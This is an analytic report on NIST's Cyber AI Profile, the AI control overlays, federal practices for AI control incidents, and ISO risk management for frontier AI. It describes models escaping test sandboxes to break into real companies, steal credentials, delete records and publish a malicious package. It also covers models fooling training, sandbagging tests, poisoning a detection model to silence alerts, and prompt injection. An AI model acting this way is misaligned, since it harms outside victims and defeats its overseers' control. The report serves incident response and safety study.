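Each subcategory has a proposed priority, considerations and references for each focus area. Priority 1 is high, 2 is moderate and 3 is "foundational", which Megas and colleagues say does not mean low. They call the ranking subjective and expect organisations to adjust it. The Defend column also lists sample opportunities, which are ways AI could help achieve the subcategory's outcome.

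Many cells contain only the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply", which means the profile identifies no need for a different method for AI. Of the 31 subcategories under Govern, 18 have this phrase in the Secure column and 22 in the Thwart column. Some of these cells still carry a high priority. For example, the methods for handling supplier risk (GV.SC-07) stay largely the same for AI systems, but the subcategory is priority 1 under Secure. Much of the profile therefore helps a security team decide which of its existing jobs to do sooner.

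Some additions are more specific. Under Defend, Megas and colleagues describe a detection model that keeps learning from a network's daily traffic. An intruder repeatedly triggers its alarm without disturbing anything, until the model learns to treat this behaviour as a false alarm and stops alerting the operators. The intruder can then use the same behaviour in a real attack. Megas and colleagues suggest switching off continuous learning or checking the data before the model learns from it. The law-firm blog Inside Privacy gives examples from the later functions, such as working out what new monitoring an organisation needs to track an AI system's actions, and searching an incident for signs that the attacker used AI.

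The profile deliberately leaves "AI" undefined. Its examples range from large language models to search engines and expert systems, so the same outcomes apply to a hospital's scheduling software and an unreleased frontier model. This breadth should help the profile stay relevant, but it also means that few of the considerations are written specifically for frontier developers.

### An outcome that carries over and one that strains

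The subcategories on software inventory and change management show how well, and how badly, a CSF outcome can fit AI.

| | Keep an inventory of software, services and systems (ID.AM-02) | Manage changes and assess their risk (ID.RA-07) |
|---|---|---|
| General | AI is increasingly embedded in existing systems, which makes it harder to keep the inventory current | The effect of a change is hard to predict, so keep version records of hardware, software, settings and training data |
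| Secure | Priority 2. Standard practices apply, but embedded AI can be hard to spot, especially in purchased systems | Priority 2. Even small changes may bring risks that nobody can know in advance |
| Defend | Priority 2. List models, programming interfaces, keys, agents and data, with their integrations and permissions | Priority 1. Standard practices apply, and matter more because defences are critical |
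| Thwart | Priority 3. Standard practices apply | Priority 1. Standard practices apply, because even minor changes could open weaknesses to AI-enabled attacks |

Existing inventory methods work well for AI. Suppose an update adds an AI assistant to a company's accounting software. Last year's inventory lists the software but not the assistant, which can now read every invoice. The security team needs to add the assistant and record what it may access, which it can do with the methods it already uses. The one weakness is that the instruction to record agents and their permissions is in the Defend column, although a customer-service agent needs an entry just as much as a defensive one.

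Change management is harder. In ordinary software, an engineer proposes a change, a reviewer reads the altered code and estimates the effect, and the change goes ahead if the risk looks acceptable. A developer who fine-tunes a model to be more polite can't tell from the new weights whether the model has also become easier to trick. Megas and colleagues concede that it can be difficult or impossible to predict the effect of a change without making it and testing the result. The developer then has to make the change before assessing its risk.

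Assessing the risk of a change, as ID.RA-07 requires, might take a company that adjusts a spam filter an afternoon in a test environment. For a frontier developer, the change may be a long training run, and the developer can assess the new model only once it exists. By then its weights are worth stealing, and if it is an agent, it can act during the tests. The developer can still meet ID.RA-07 by keeping records and testing before release, but this safeguard depends on the quality of the tests, and a model could pass them by sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming.

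Secure is the most difficult part of this subcategory but gets a priority of 2, while Defend and Thwart need only standard practices and get the higher priority of 1. This is consistent with the profile's rule that priority does not reflect how hard an outcome is to achieve. But a team that works through the high priorities first, as the profile suggests, may reach one of the hardest problems late.

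### What reviewers found missing

NIST discussed the draft at a workshop on 14 January 2026. According to NIST, participants supported the profile but thought AI agents might need special treatment in all three focus areas, with more examples. They also found AI systems hard to test and manage, and discussed whether performance metrics, certification and benchmarks could help. Change management has the same weakness, since an organisation without good tests has little to base its assessment on.

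Participants were also unsure how accountability for AI security outcomes should work in practice, although the draft tells organisations to make a human responsible for an AI system's actions. Some organisations have set up multidisciplinary governance bodies or appointed chief AI officers, but participants still regarded a human in the loop as the current standard.

Written comments from industry were more detailed on agents. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity Coalition Hacking Policy Council Comment on NIST Cyber AI Profile* summarises two submissions. In one, the Cybersecurity Coalition asks NIST to cover agents under each CSF function, address agents that interact with each other without human involvement, and provide guidance on telling human identities from AI ones. These requests build on the draft, which already recommends giving each AI system a unique, traceable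 identity and only the permissions it needs. The Coalition also asks NIST to expand the draft's material on the AI lifecycle, because retraining and updates can introduce new risks long after deployment.

The participants' other requests were mostly practical:

- a workbook that users can filter, and a machine-readable version, in place of some seventy pages of static tables
- use cases, for instance on the security of industrial equipment
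- resources for smaller organisations, at the level of implementation as well as overall risk management
- bills of materials for AI, which record the components of a system

Participants also asked NIST not to make the guidance too specific, because it would become outdated. This request is hard to reconcile with the request for more examples in a single document, particularly for agents, where examples are likely to become outdated fastest. NIST could sensibly keep the profile general and put the detail in the control overlays, which it can revise one volume at a time.

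NIST received more than 1,400 comments through the workshop and the public comment period, and held three online working sessions in the spring to try out its proposed responses. The first, on 28 April, covered the wording of the priorities and considerations, among other topics. The agenda for 5 May, in NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), listed separate discussions of agents and zero trust. The session on 12 May was about usability. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026), published in August, lists governance, the profile's stability over time and the need for a consistent vocabulary among the main themes of the January discussions.

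NIST had planned to release the initial public draft in 2026. In mid-November, the status on its project page, which it has renamed NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, was still "Reviewing Comments", and the only draft there was from December 2025. Organisations can use that draft now, but NIST warned when releasing it that it could change significantly.

### Control overlays for AI systems

An organisation that follows the profile still has to find safeguards that achieve the profile's outcomes, and NIST is writing SP 800-53 control overlays to help. NIST renamed the project in October 2026. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, lists five use cases: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems, and security controls for AI developers.

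NIST (2026) planned five volumes in an outline for the January workshop. By 2 December 2026, the project page had little beyond that outline and a concept paper from August 2025.

| Planned volume | Subject | Text on the project page |
|---|---|---|
| IR 8605 | Overview and method | Part of the January 2026 outline |
| IR 8605A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI | January 2026 outline with sample controls |
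| IR 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI | Concept paper only |
| IR 8605C | Security controls for AI developers | Concept paper only |
| IR 8605D | Using single agents and multi-agent systems | Concept paper only |

The work is behind schedule. NIST first aimed for a public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In the January outline, NIST moved the date for the first two volumes to the third quarter, which ended in June 2026. It intends to finish the whole series in 2027 if it has the resources.

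#### From an attack to a control

NIST builds an overlay in three steps:

1. It takes the attacks and mitigations in Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy and maps them to controls in SP 800-53.
2. It marks the controls that an organisation should already have because they belong to NIST's baseline for moderate-impact systems.
3. It tailors the controls to the use case. It can change the requirement itself, suggest a value for a blank, or add to the explanation.

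The profile lists CM-04, the control on impact analysis, among the controls under ID.RA-07. In the catalogue, CM-04 requires an organisation to analyse a change before making it. For predictive AI, NIST explains that minor configuration changes could significantly alter how a model behaves, and extends the analysis to the software, the data pipeline and the model's behaviour. The analysis must still come before the change, so the difficulty with that order remains. NIST is also considering an enhancement, CM-04(01), that calls for separate test environments. This would fit the problem better, because the organisation could make the change and study the result there before using the model for real work.

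The outline tailors eleven sample controls in this way, adding explanatory text to each but no new requirements. For the control on vulnerability scanning, it also suggests scanning when the system is deployed, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals that depend on the risk. NIST lists 48 further controls and enhancements for possible inclusion, and asks whether it should add any that the catalogue lacks.

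#### What the overlays give a frontier developer

Ee and colleagues' 2023 request for a catalogue of frontier AI controls is still mostly unmet. NIST has a workable method and a template, but it has applied them only to predictive AI in two business settings: using sensor data to predict equipment failures and order maintenance, and screening job applicants' CVs. Some of the advice would be useful to any developer. For instance, to apply least privilege, a developer might give each training pipeline and monitoring agent its own identity and limit service accounts to specific datasets, model files and computing resources, which is close to what it needs to protect its weights.

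The volumes on developers and agents should matter most for frontier AI, but they come last in the planned order. The moderate-impact baseline may also be too low, because it suits a maintenance model, while the developer of a frontier model has to consider attacks by foreign intelligence services. NIST plans to revisit the baseline. Meanwhile, academic researchers have assembled their own hybrid control sets.

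Even a complete series of overlays would cover only part of what Ee and colleagues wanted, because the overlays concentrate on confidentiality, integrity and availability, the traditional aims of information security. They can help a developer stop someone from stealing or tampering with a model, but not decide what the model should refuse to do for a paying customer.

### What companies told NIST about agents

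While the profile was out for comment, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was also asking for information on the security of AI agents. It asked about attacks, such as hidden instructions in a web page that an agent reads. It also asked about the damage an uncompromised agent can do if it has the wrong objective, or if it satisfies the letter of its instructions in a way its operator never intended.

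*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement that agents bring new security threats and that worries about these threats are holding back adoption. Most commenters thought basic cybersecurity principles still applied but would need adapting. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a digest from the Technology Policy Institute, a US think tank, counts more than 80 substantive filings. The most common position, shared by Amazon and Microsoft, was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks with profiles and overlays for agents rather than build a separate one. This lends some support to NIST's approach, though companies that already comply with the existing frameworks have a reason to prefer it.

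Many of the filings also argued that a model's own refusals are not enough. Some cited adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence, that got past protections against prompt injection and jailbreaks more than 90% of the time. Perplexity, CrowdStrike and the Frontier Model Forum were among those that wanted at least one deterministic layer outside the model, meaning a fixed rule that gives the same result every time. For example, if a malicious email persuades an agent to send a customer list to a stranger, a mail server that only allows messages to approved addresses will block the message. The rule adds diversity to the defences because it doesn't share the model's vulnerability to manipulation.

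Cognition, which makes a coding agent, used similar reasoning to recommend isolating agents in virtual machines rather than containers, a lighter way of separating programs. Containers on one computer share the core of its operating system, and a flaw in that core could let an agent escape from any of them, so ten containers may provide only one layer of protection.

Other companies focused on human approval. Docusign described an agent that renews a $1 million contract without human approval. Requiring approval for every action would make agents much less useful, so several companies proposed increasing oversight as the stakes and the agent's autonomy rise.

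These opinions come from companies that often sell the safeguard they recommend. Wallsten and Oh Lam point out that several firms are promoting their own approaches to agent identity as the foundation for a standard, and that whichever design NIST chooses will become the default. They also doubt that voluntary guidance will stay voluntary, since courts may treat a NIST standard as the measure of reasonable care, and insurers and government buyers may require it. ACT, an association of app developers, warned that guidance written for the largest companies could shut out small ones.

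### Harm outside the profile's scope

Megas and colleagues put everything beyond cybersecurity outside the profile's scope. For a frontier developer, this leaves out some of the most serious decisions.

A developer could achieve all 106 outcomes in the NIST Cybersecurity Framework and still have a paying customer get accurate help from its model with making a pathogen. In this case, nobody breaks in, no confidential data leaks and the service stays up. The outcomes can all be met because the model works as designed and the harm falls on people outside the company.

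The Thwart column doesn't close this gap, since it is written for the targets of AI-enabled attacks. A bank can use it to prepare for phishing emails that a model wrote. The model's developer has to work out how much the model helps criminals and whether to release it anyway. The CSF has no outcome for measuring dangerous capabilities or for deciding whether to train a model. A developer could write such decisions into its risk tolerance or its change management, but the idea would have to come from outside the CSF.

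Arguably, a cybersecurity profile was never meant to cover the wider risks of AI. NIST has the AI RMF for those, and the AI RMF refers organisations to the CSF for cybersecurity. NIST also has separate guidelines on managing the misuse of powerful models, which its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* names alongside the profile and the AI RMF. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's summary of its comments, the Hacking Policy Council wanted an even sharper line between security risks and concerns such as bias or hallucination, because people find, confirm, fix and disclose them in different ways. A network security team is also the wrong group to judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon.

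This is a good defence of the document, but it limits what a developer can claim from following the profile. Even full use of the profile would be evidence that the company protects its systems well, but an outsider would learn very little from it about whether the company's latest model is safe to release.

The line between security and model behaviour is much less clear for agents. Suppose an agent with valid credentials deletes a customer database because it was told to free up storage. No attacker was involved, and the agent stayed within its permissions. The customer has still lost access to its data, which is a failure of availability and so a cybersecurity matter, even though the model's behaviour caused it. The draft asks organisations to consider the uncertainties of autonomous behaviour when they list threats (ID.RA-03), but its example is an AI system that someone manipulates into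 running code. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that the existing federal definitions of an incident don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm.

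## Handling incidents caused by an AI system

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed that their models had escaped test environments and broken into real organisations. Companies usually write their incident plans for outside attackers, but these incidents involved none. In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for such incidents. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls them the most detailed federal guidance yet on securing the environments where companies test models. The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but the NSA (2026) urges every organisation that uses AI to adopt them.

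### The AI system as the source

A cybersecurity incident is one in which a system or its information is the target, whereas an AI control incident is one in which an AI system is the source. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that breach its operator's explicit or implied limits. The agent doesn't have to affect anyone outside the company. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident but didn't.

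Commands from an adversary also count as instructions. If an attacker hides a command in a web page and an agent obeys it, the agencies treat the attack, not the agent, as the primary cause. The two types of incident therefore only partly overlap.

| Event | Cybersecurity incident? | AI control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Spies copy a model's weights | Yes | No, people did it |
| An agent obeys an attacker's hidden command and sends out customer data | Yes | No, an adversary instructed it |
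| An agent breaks into another company's server during a test | Yes, for the other company | Yes |
| An agent makes a payment that nobody authorised | Not necessarily | Yes |
| An agent moves a robot arm in a way its operator ruled out | Not necessarily | Yes |

The last two rows are uncertain because the federal definition of a cybersecurity incident also covers violations of a company's security and acceptable use policies. A company whose policy forbids agents from making payments could therefore call the unauthorised payment a cybersecurity incident too, so the size of the overlap depends partly on how companies write their policies.

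The NSA's press release uses a looser definition, in which an agent takes significant actions with real-world impacts outside the user's intent. An agent that breaks its limits but affects nothing outside the test environment may not meet this definition, although it meets the joint one.

Classification also depends on the cause, which responders often don't know at first. A security team that sees an agent copying files at night can't tell from the copying alone whether an attacker planted a command. The team should stop the agent and keep the logs either way, but the next steps differ. If there was an attacker, the team looks for them. If the agent acted by itself, the same model may have the same tendency in thousands of other sessions, and the team has to worry about those too.

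Most AI incidents on record had no attacker. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) cites an analysis of 169 incidents that the media reported between 1988 and 2021, of which 95% were unintentional. Those systems were mostly far simpler than today's agents, and the unintentional incidents include user error and discrimination, so the figure is weak evidence of how often agents break their limits. It does suggest that a response plan shouldn't begin with a search for an intruder.

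### The ten practices

The practices follow the CSF fairly closely. The Prepare stage combines Govern, Identify and Protect. The next three stages, Detect, Respond and Recover, keep their CSF names, and Report is a separate stage.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of the organisation and its staff |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Checking and securing the monitors |
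| Respond | 5. Collecting, keeping and analysing evidence; 6. Mitigating and shutting down undesired activity |
| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties; 9. Notifying the government; 10. Sharing information publicly |

#### Prepare

The agencies break each practice into recommendations and tag most of them with the CSF outcomes they support.

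| Recommendation | CSF outcome |
|---|---|
| Limit an agent's access to what its task requires (1.1) | PR.AA-05, access permissions |
| Limit its network access and its communication with other agents (1.2, 1.5) | PR.IR-01, protecting networks from unauthorised access and use |
| Build ways to stop an agent quickly (1.7) | RS.MI-01, containing incidents |
| Expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations often (1.8) | ID.RA-05 and ID.RA-06, assessing risks and choosing responses |
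| Test the controls before use (1.9) and run incident drills (2.2) | ID.IM-02, improving through tests and exercises |
| Set criteria and severity scores for incidents (2.1) | ID.RA-06, and RS.MA-03, sorting and prioritising incidents |

PR.AA-05 applies to agents with little change because they hold permissions as other users do. Security teams normally use PR.IR-01 to keep unauthorised users out of a network, but here they have to use it to confine an authorised agent to the network. RS.MI-01 belongs to the Respond function but appears under Prepare because a developer has to build the means of stopping an agent before they are needed.

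The agencies also want developers to work with independent external auditors. Johnson reports that critics think Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few small research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies don't use established incident response firms. Those firms know how to investigate a break-in, but it is less clear that they could work out why a model carried one out.

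#### Detect and respond

Practice 4 exists because a developer can't assume its monitors will work. According to Johnson, the agencies warn against relying only on AI systems to watch and restrain other AI systems. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier companies do almost exactly that, because their tests produce too much data for people to read. The agencies' advice is sensible, but people still can't read all the data, so companies will probably have to choose which alerts and tests people should review.

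In the Respond stage, the developer preserves evidence and shuts the activity down. Johnson describes "shut down policies" that govern when a company should take a model or test offline. Johnson also describes a larger role for executives, who should learn the relevant risks before they decide to pause or restart a project. An agent can do a lot of damage while staff wait for an executive to decide. Recommendation 1.6 addresses this delay by having the developer decide in advance how to respond to defined scenarios and automate the enforcement of those responses.

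#### Recover and report

Recover has one practice, on safely restarting the developer's agents. Report has three, each for a different audience. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes formal notification to a designated authority from the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Practice 9 resembles formal notification, and practice 10 resembles the continuing exchange. All the practices are voluntary, however, so practice 9 creates no legal duty to notify anyone.

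### Recommendations without a CSF tag

Ten of the thirteen recommendations from 1.1 to 2.3 have a CSF tag. The three without one are 1.3, on telling agents the scope and limits of their task; 1.6, on the policy of prepared responses; and 2.3, on channels for outsiders to report incidents. The missing tags may or may not indicate a gap in the CSF, and the interpretation that follows is not the agencies' own.

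Recommendations 1.6 and 2.3 probably don't reveal a gap, because both refer to NIST's incident response guide, Special Publication 800-61, which connects them to the CSF. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, by the NIST computer scientist Nelson (2026), explains that the guide's 2025 revision is a CSF Community Profile.

Recommendation 1.3 has no reference, and here the CSF does seem to have a gap. Organisations tell staff what they may not do through training and policy, and the CSF has outcomes for both. It controls software through configuration and access. None of its outcomes describes giving software a rule in words and expecting it to comply, presumably because very little software could do so when NIST developed the framework. An agent needs both kinds of control, since a developer can restrict its access like a program's and also instruct it like an employee.

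An instruction can count as a safeguard even though the agent may ignore it. Employees ignore their training too, and the CSF still includes training. A note in the Cyber AI Profile extending the policy outcomes to agents would probably be enough to close the gap.

### Anthropic's four incidents

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through an unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents the company had found by 30 July. In August, Anthropic found a fourth while assembling records for METR, which is investigating independently. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

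All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside firm, Irregular. In these exercises, a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it available.

- In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.
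- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, in four separate runs. It took credentials, reached several hundred rows of production data and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
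- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company and stopped when it realised that the company was real.

#### Whether they meet the definition

Agents took the actions, and the actions were plainly significant. It is less clear whether the actions were uninstructed or whether the models breached any limit, because Anthropic had told the models to break into something and none of the prompts stated which systems were in scope. On a strict reading, a model that attacked whatever it could reach was following its instructions.

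That reading is hard to defend, because the definition includes implicit limits. An exercise about a made-up company implies that real companies are off limits. The agencies also list the exploitation of a misconfiguration caused by human error among their examples of a control incident. All four cases therefore seem to qualify. Opus 4.7 is the most debatable because it mistook the real company for its assigned target, but the definition depends on what the operator directed, not on what the model believed. The incidents were also ordinary cybersecurity incidents for the companies whose systems the models entered.

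#### Which practices bear on them

The agencies wrote the practices after these incidents became public, so a good match is unsurprising and doesn't prove that the practices would have prevented the incidents.

Limits on network access (1.5) are the most direct remedy. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. But neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection, and either could have marked PR.IR-01 as achieved in good faith. They needed to test the control (1.9). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had relied largely on a single layer, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic now wants its testing partners to verify the isolation before each evaluation begins and to confirm that the exercise can be solved, since agents given an impossible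 task tend to look for a way round it.

Clear limits (1.3) might also have helped. In July, Anthropic thought the models probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompt had explained what was in scope. It now asks partners to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions ("You do not have internet access"), because a description can turn out to be false. Later experiments partly support the case for clear limits. When researchers re-ran Opus 4.7 with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. But when they gave Mythos 5 clearer signs that the systems were real, it carried on until the evidence was unambiguous.

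Detection failed for months. Nobody intervened during the runs, though each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic didn't find the January incident until August. The two victims it had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything either, so they wouldn't have used a channel for outside reports (2.3).

Keeping evidence (practice 5) worked much better, because the company could search old transcripts. It began the review on 23 July, stopped all cyber evaluations that day, identified three incidents the next day and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. Before resuming internal evaluations, it added a monitor that blocks escape attempts and alerts a person, and moved high-risk tests to stronger isolation, which is close to what practice 7 requires.

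Johnson reports that many researchers at frontier companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer. Anthropic's search doesn't support that many serious incidents at Anthropic. The search did find cases where models used misconfigurations in Anthropic's test environments without compromising anything outside them. These cases would count at least as near-misses under the agencies' definitions.

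#### What the practices could not have settled

Following the practices would not have explained why Anthropic's models behaved as they did. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September. It now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that its surroundings are real, and to recklessness in pursuit of a task. It also regretted relying on Claude's statements to make strong claims about what Claude believed.

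The transcripts were available in both months. Researchers changed their minds after reading them more closely, re-running the models from chosen points with altered evidence, and examining the models' internal activity. This was research that went beyond evidence collection, though it depended on the evidence collected, and it still didn't find a definite cause in the training of Mythos 5.

A developer deciding whether to restart can verify its containment, as practice 7 requires, and still put a model with the same tendencies back into it. Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise and ran each of its models 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for the later Mythos 5.1 and 31% for Opus 5. These rates are probably higher than in normal use, because the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models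 also did harm only after stating that the environment was fake, which was true. Even so, the results give a developer information about the models' tendencies that verifying containment can't provide.

How to rate severity is also unsettled, and the agencies list severity scores as future work. The internal research model stopped without prompting, which makes its case look like the mildest, but it usually kept attacking when researchers re-ran it from points in the transcript. It may therefore have stopped by luck, and a scale based only on the damage done would not reflect that.

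### Who is responsible

NIST held a workshop on AI incidents on 14 May 2026, which it described as a response to a new class of incidents in which AI systems are both targets and sources of risk. At least two of Anthropic's four incidents had already happened by then, but nobody had noticed them.

The findings, which NIST published in November as Internal Report 8621, cover attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. At the workshop, NIST proposed two workstreams, one to update its cybersecurity guidance to cover attacks on AI and the other to write recommendations for misuse and malfunction, particularly where they threaten national security or public safety. This division fits fairly well with the distinction between AI as the target of an incident and AI as its source. However, an agent that breaks into another company's systems falls under both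 workstreams, so its developer would need the two sets of guidance to agree.

In an abstract for the workshop (NIST, 2026), Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services argued that organisations are deploying AI faster than they update their incident plans. NIST's list of future work includes monitoring, collecting evidence, sharing information about incidents, and clarifying the roles of developers, deployers and users.

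Anthropic's incidents show that the list of parties may need to be longer. The open connection resulted from a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which builds tests and isn't obviously a developer, a deployer or a user. It is also unclear which company was the "operator" whose limits the models breached. Anthropic has said that it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. That is a good attitude for one company to take, but the next pair of companies would still have to work out which of them should check the connection.

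### Where recovery breaks down

The CSF's Recover function and practice 7 both mainly concern an organisation's own systems. Much of the harm in Anthropic's incidents fell on other people, and they could undo only some of it:

- The affected companies can replace stolen credentials once they know about the theft.
- A company can restore deleted records if it has a backup.
- The Python repository removed the malicious package in less than an hour, but the owners of the fifteen systems that had run it still had to deal with whatever it did there.
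- Nobody can make copied data secret again. Even if everyone who holds a copy deletes it, the company it came from has to take their word for it.

The victims also went through the stages in a different order, because they learned of the incident from Anthropic's report and could not begin to recover until then. The agencies advise organisations to use the practices continuously, which here means contacting affected parties well before the developer has finished its own recovery.

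Recovery can also mean restoring the model. In February 2026, Anthropic saw signs that Mythos Preview was learning to fool its training process. It discarded three days of training and resumed from a checkpoint saved before the behaviour appeared. This was a standard recovery, because Anthropic had a clean backup and knew when the damage began. It had no such date for the biased reasoning in Mythos 5. Several older Claude models scored worse than Mythos 5 on Anthropic's test for this problem, so an older version might have been no cleaner. Further training on tasks that reward a model for respecting boundaries reduced the problem in an experimental version, but this repairs the model rather than restoring an earlier one, and the developer has to test it like any other change.

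Copied weights are the hardest case to handle. Anthropic found no sign that Claude had copied itself in the three incidents it disclosed in July. If an agent or a thief did get a copy of a model onto a machine outside the developer's control, the copy would still be running after the developer had shut down its own agents, fixed the weakness, notified the government and safely resumed work. Retraining would improve the developer's next model but would not change the copy. The agencies tell developers to pay particular attention to channels for copying weights (1.4). This guidance relies almost entirely on prevention, which is probably right because none of the later stages can make up for a failure to prevent copying.

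After that, much of the response depends on other organisations. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* for comprehensive emergency protocols for cases in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. A developer could help by keeping an up-to-date record of what each model can do and a list of the people to notify first if a copy left the developer's control.

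## Applying the ISO risk process to frontier models

Emergency plans limit the damage after something has gone wrong, but a developer also has to decide beforehand how much danger it will accept. ISO 31000 offers a process for making that decision. Ziosi and colleagues went through its five steps for frontier AI and listed 39 open problems, which they sort into three classes:

- Researchers don't yet agree on the science or the technique.
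- Frontier AI conflicts with established risk management, or its methods don't suit frontier AI.
- People broadly agree on what to do, but developers do it unevenly or not at all.

The causes of the problems differ between stages of the risk process. In planning, five of the ten problems come from poor implementation and none from a lack of consensus. In analysis, where the developer estimates how likely and how severe a harm is, five of the eleven come from a lack of consensus. More research would probably help analysis most, while companies could fix much of their planning now.

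### Risk to a company and harm to people

ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC Guide 51 can lead the same developer to different decisions. Suppose a new model could help a criminal poison a town's water supply. ISO 31000 concerns the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, so the developer would ask how a poisoning might hurt the company, for example through lawsuits or new regulation. It could respond by buying liability insurance, which is a legitimate treatment under ISO 31000 because it transfers the risk to an insurer, but the town would be in just as much danger.

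Guide 51's definition of risk concerns the probability and severity of harm to people, which insurance doesn't change. Ziosi and colleagues therefore leave transferring and accepting a risk out of their account of mitigation. A developer could bring ISO 31000's definition closer to Guide 51's by making public safety one of its objectives, but ISO 31000 leaves that choice to the company. ISO 31000 also counts good outcomes as effects of uncertainty, so a developer could weigh a gain in market share against greater danger to the public.

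This difference is the main reason the European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in 2023 for a risk-management standard written for the EU's AI Act. The Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 start from an organisation's objectives. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) explains that Article 9 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to run a documented risk-management system throughout the AI system's life. The draft standard, prEN 18228, missed its original deadline of April 2025. In October 2025 the two bodies adopted exceptional measures to finish it and the related AI standards by the end of 2026.

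The European standard covers high-risk systems. Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks have separate duties and can show compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

### Planning

During planning, an organisation defines what its system is for and whom it might affect, sets objectives, and chooses criteria for acceptable risk. Mature industries state these criteria as rates of harm. US aviation rules allow at most one failure that would prevent safe flight and landing per billion flight hours. In UK nuclear power, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

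Frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. Such thresholds are common in the twelve company policies that METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares. But a capability is only one part of a risk. A model that can find software vulnerabilities is more dangerous when criminal groups have access to it and hospitals are slow to install patches, yet its test score is the same either way. Ziosi and colleagues class this reliance on capability thresholds as a conflict with established risk management.

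Many developers also measure marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to a baseline such as human performance, the company's previous model or a competitor's model. European transport regulation similarly requires new systems to be at least as safe as existing ones. But in AI, the baseline keeps moving. If every new model adds 10% to the risk of the best existing one, each developer can truthfully call its own addition small, but the risk more than doubles after eight releases.

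The scope is also hard to define. ISO/IEC 42001 suggests that an organisation determine its role, for instance as a producer, provider or customer. A hospital that fine-tunes a model for its own doctors is a customer and partly a producer. There is no standard way to list what such a system depends on or who is responsible for each connection between its components, so the hospital and the model's supplier may each assume that the other has checked those connections.

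The developer also has to plan at the start, when it knows least. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) argues that company policies, unlike traditional risk management, have to prepare for capabilities and risks that haven't emerged yet. The standards encourage a developer to revise its objectives as it learns more. But it can also use revision as an excuse to relax an inconvenient limit, so it should at least record what it changed and why.

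### Identification

During risk identification, the organisation usually records the risks it finds in a risk register. Engineers have structured techniques for finding them. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to each part of a plant. For a cooling pipe, the guidewords give no flow, more flow and less flow, and the team works out the causes and consequences of each.

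HAZOP looks for ways a system can deviate from its design intent. A cooling pipe has a design intent, but a general-purpose model has none for most of the things people ask it to do. Working backwards from a harm to its causes avoids this problem, though it works poorly for dangers that build on each other, such as a race between companies.

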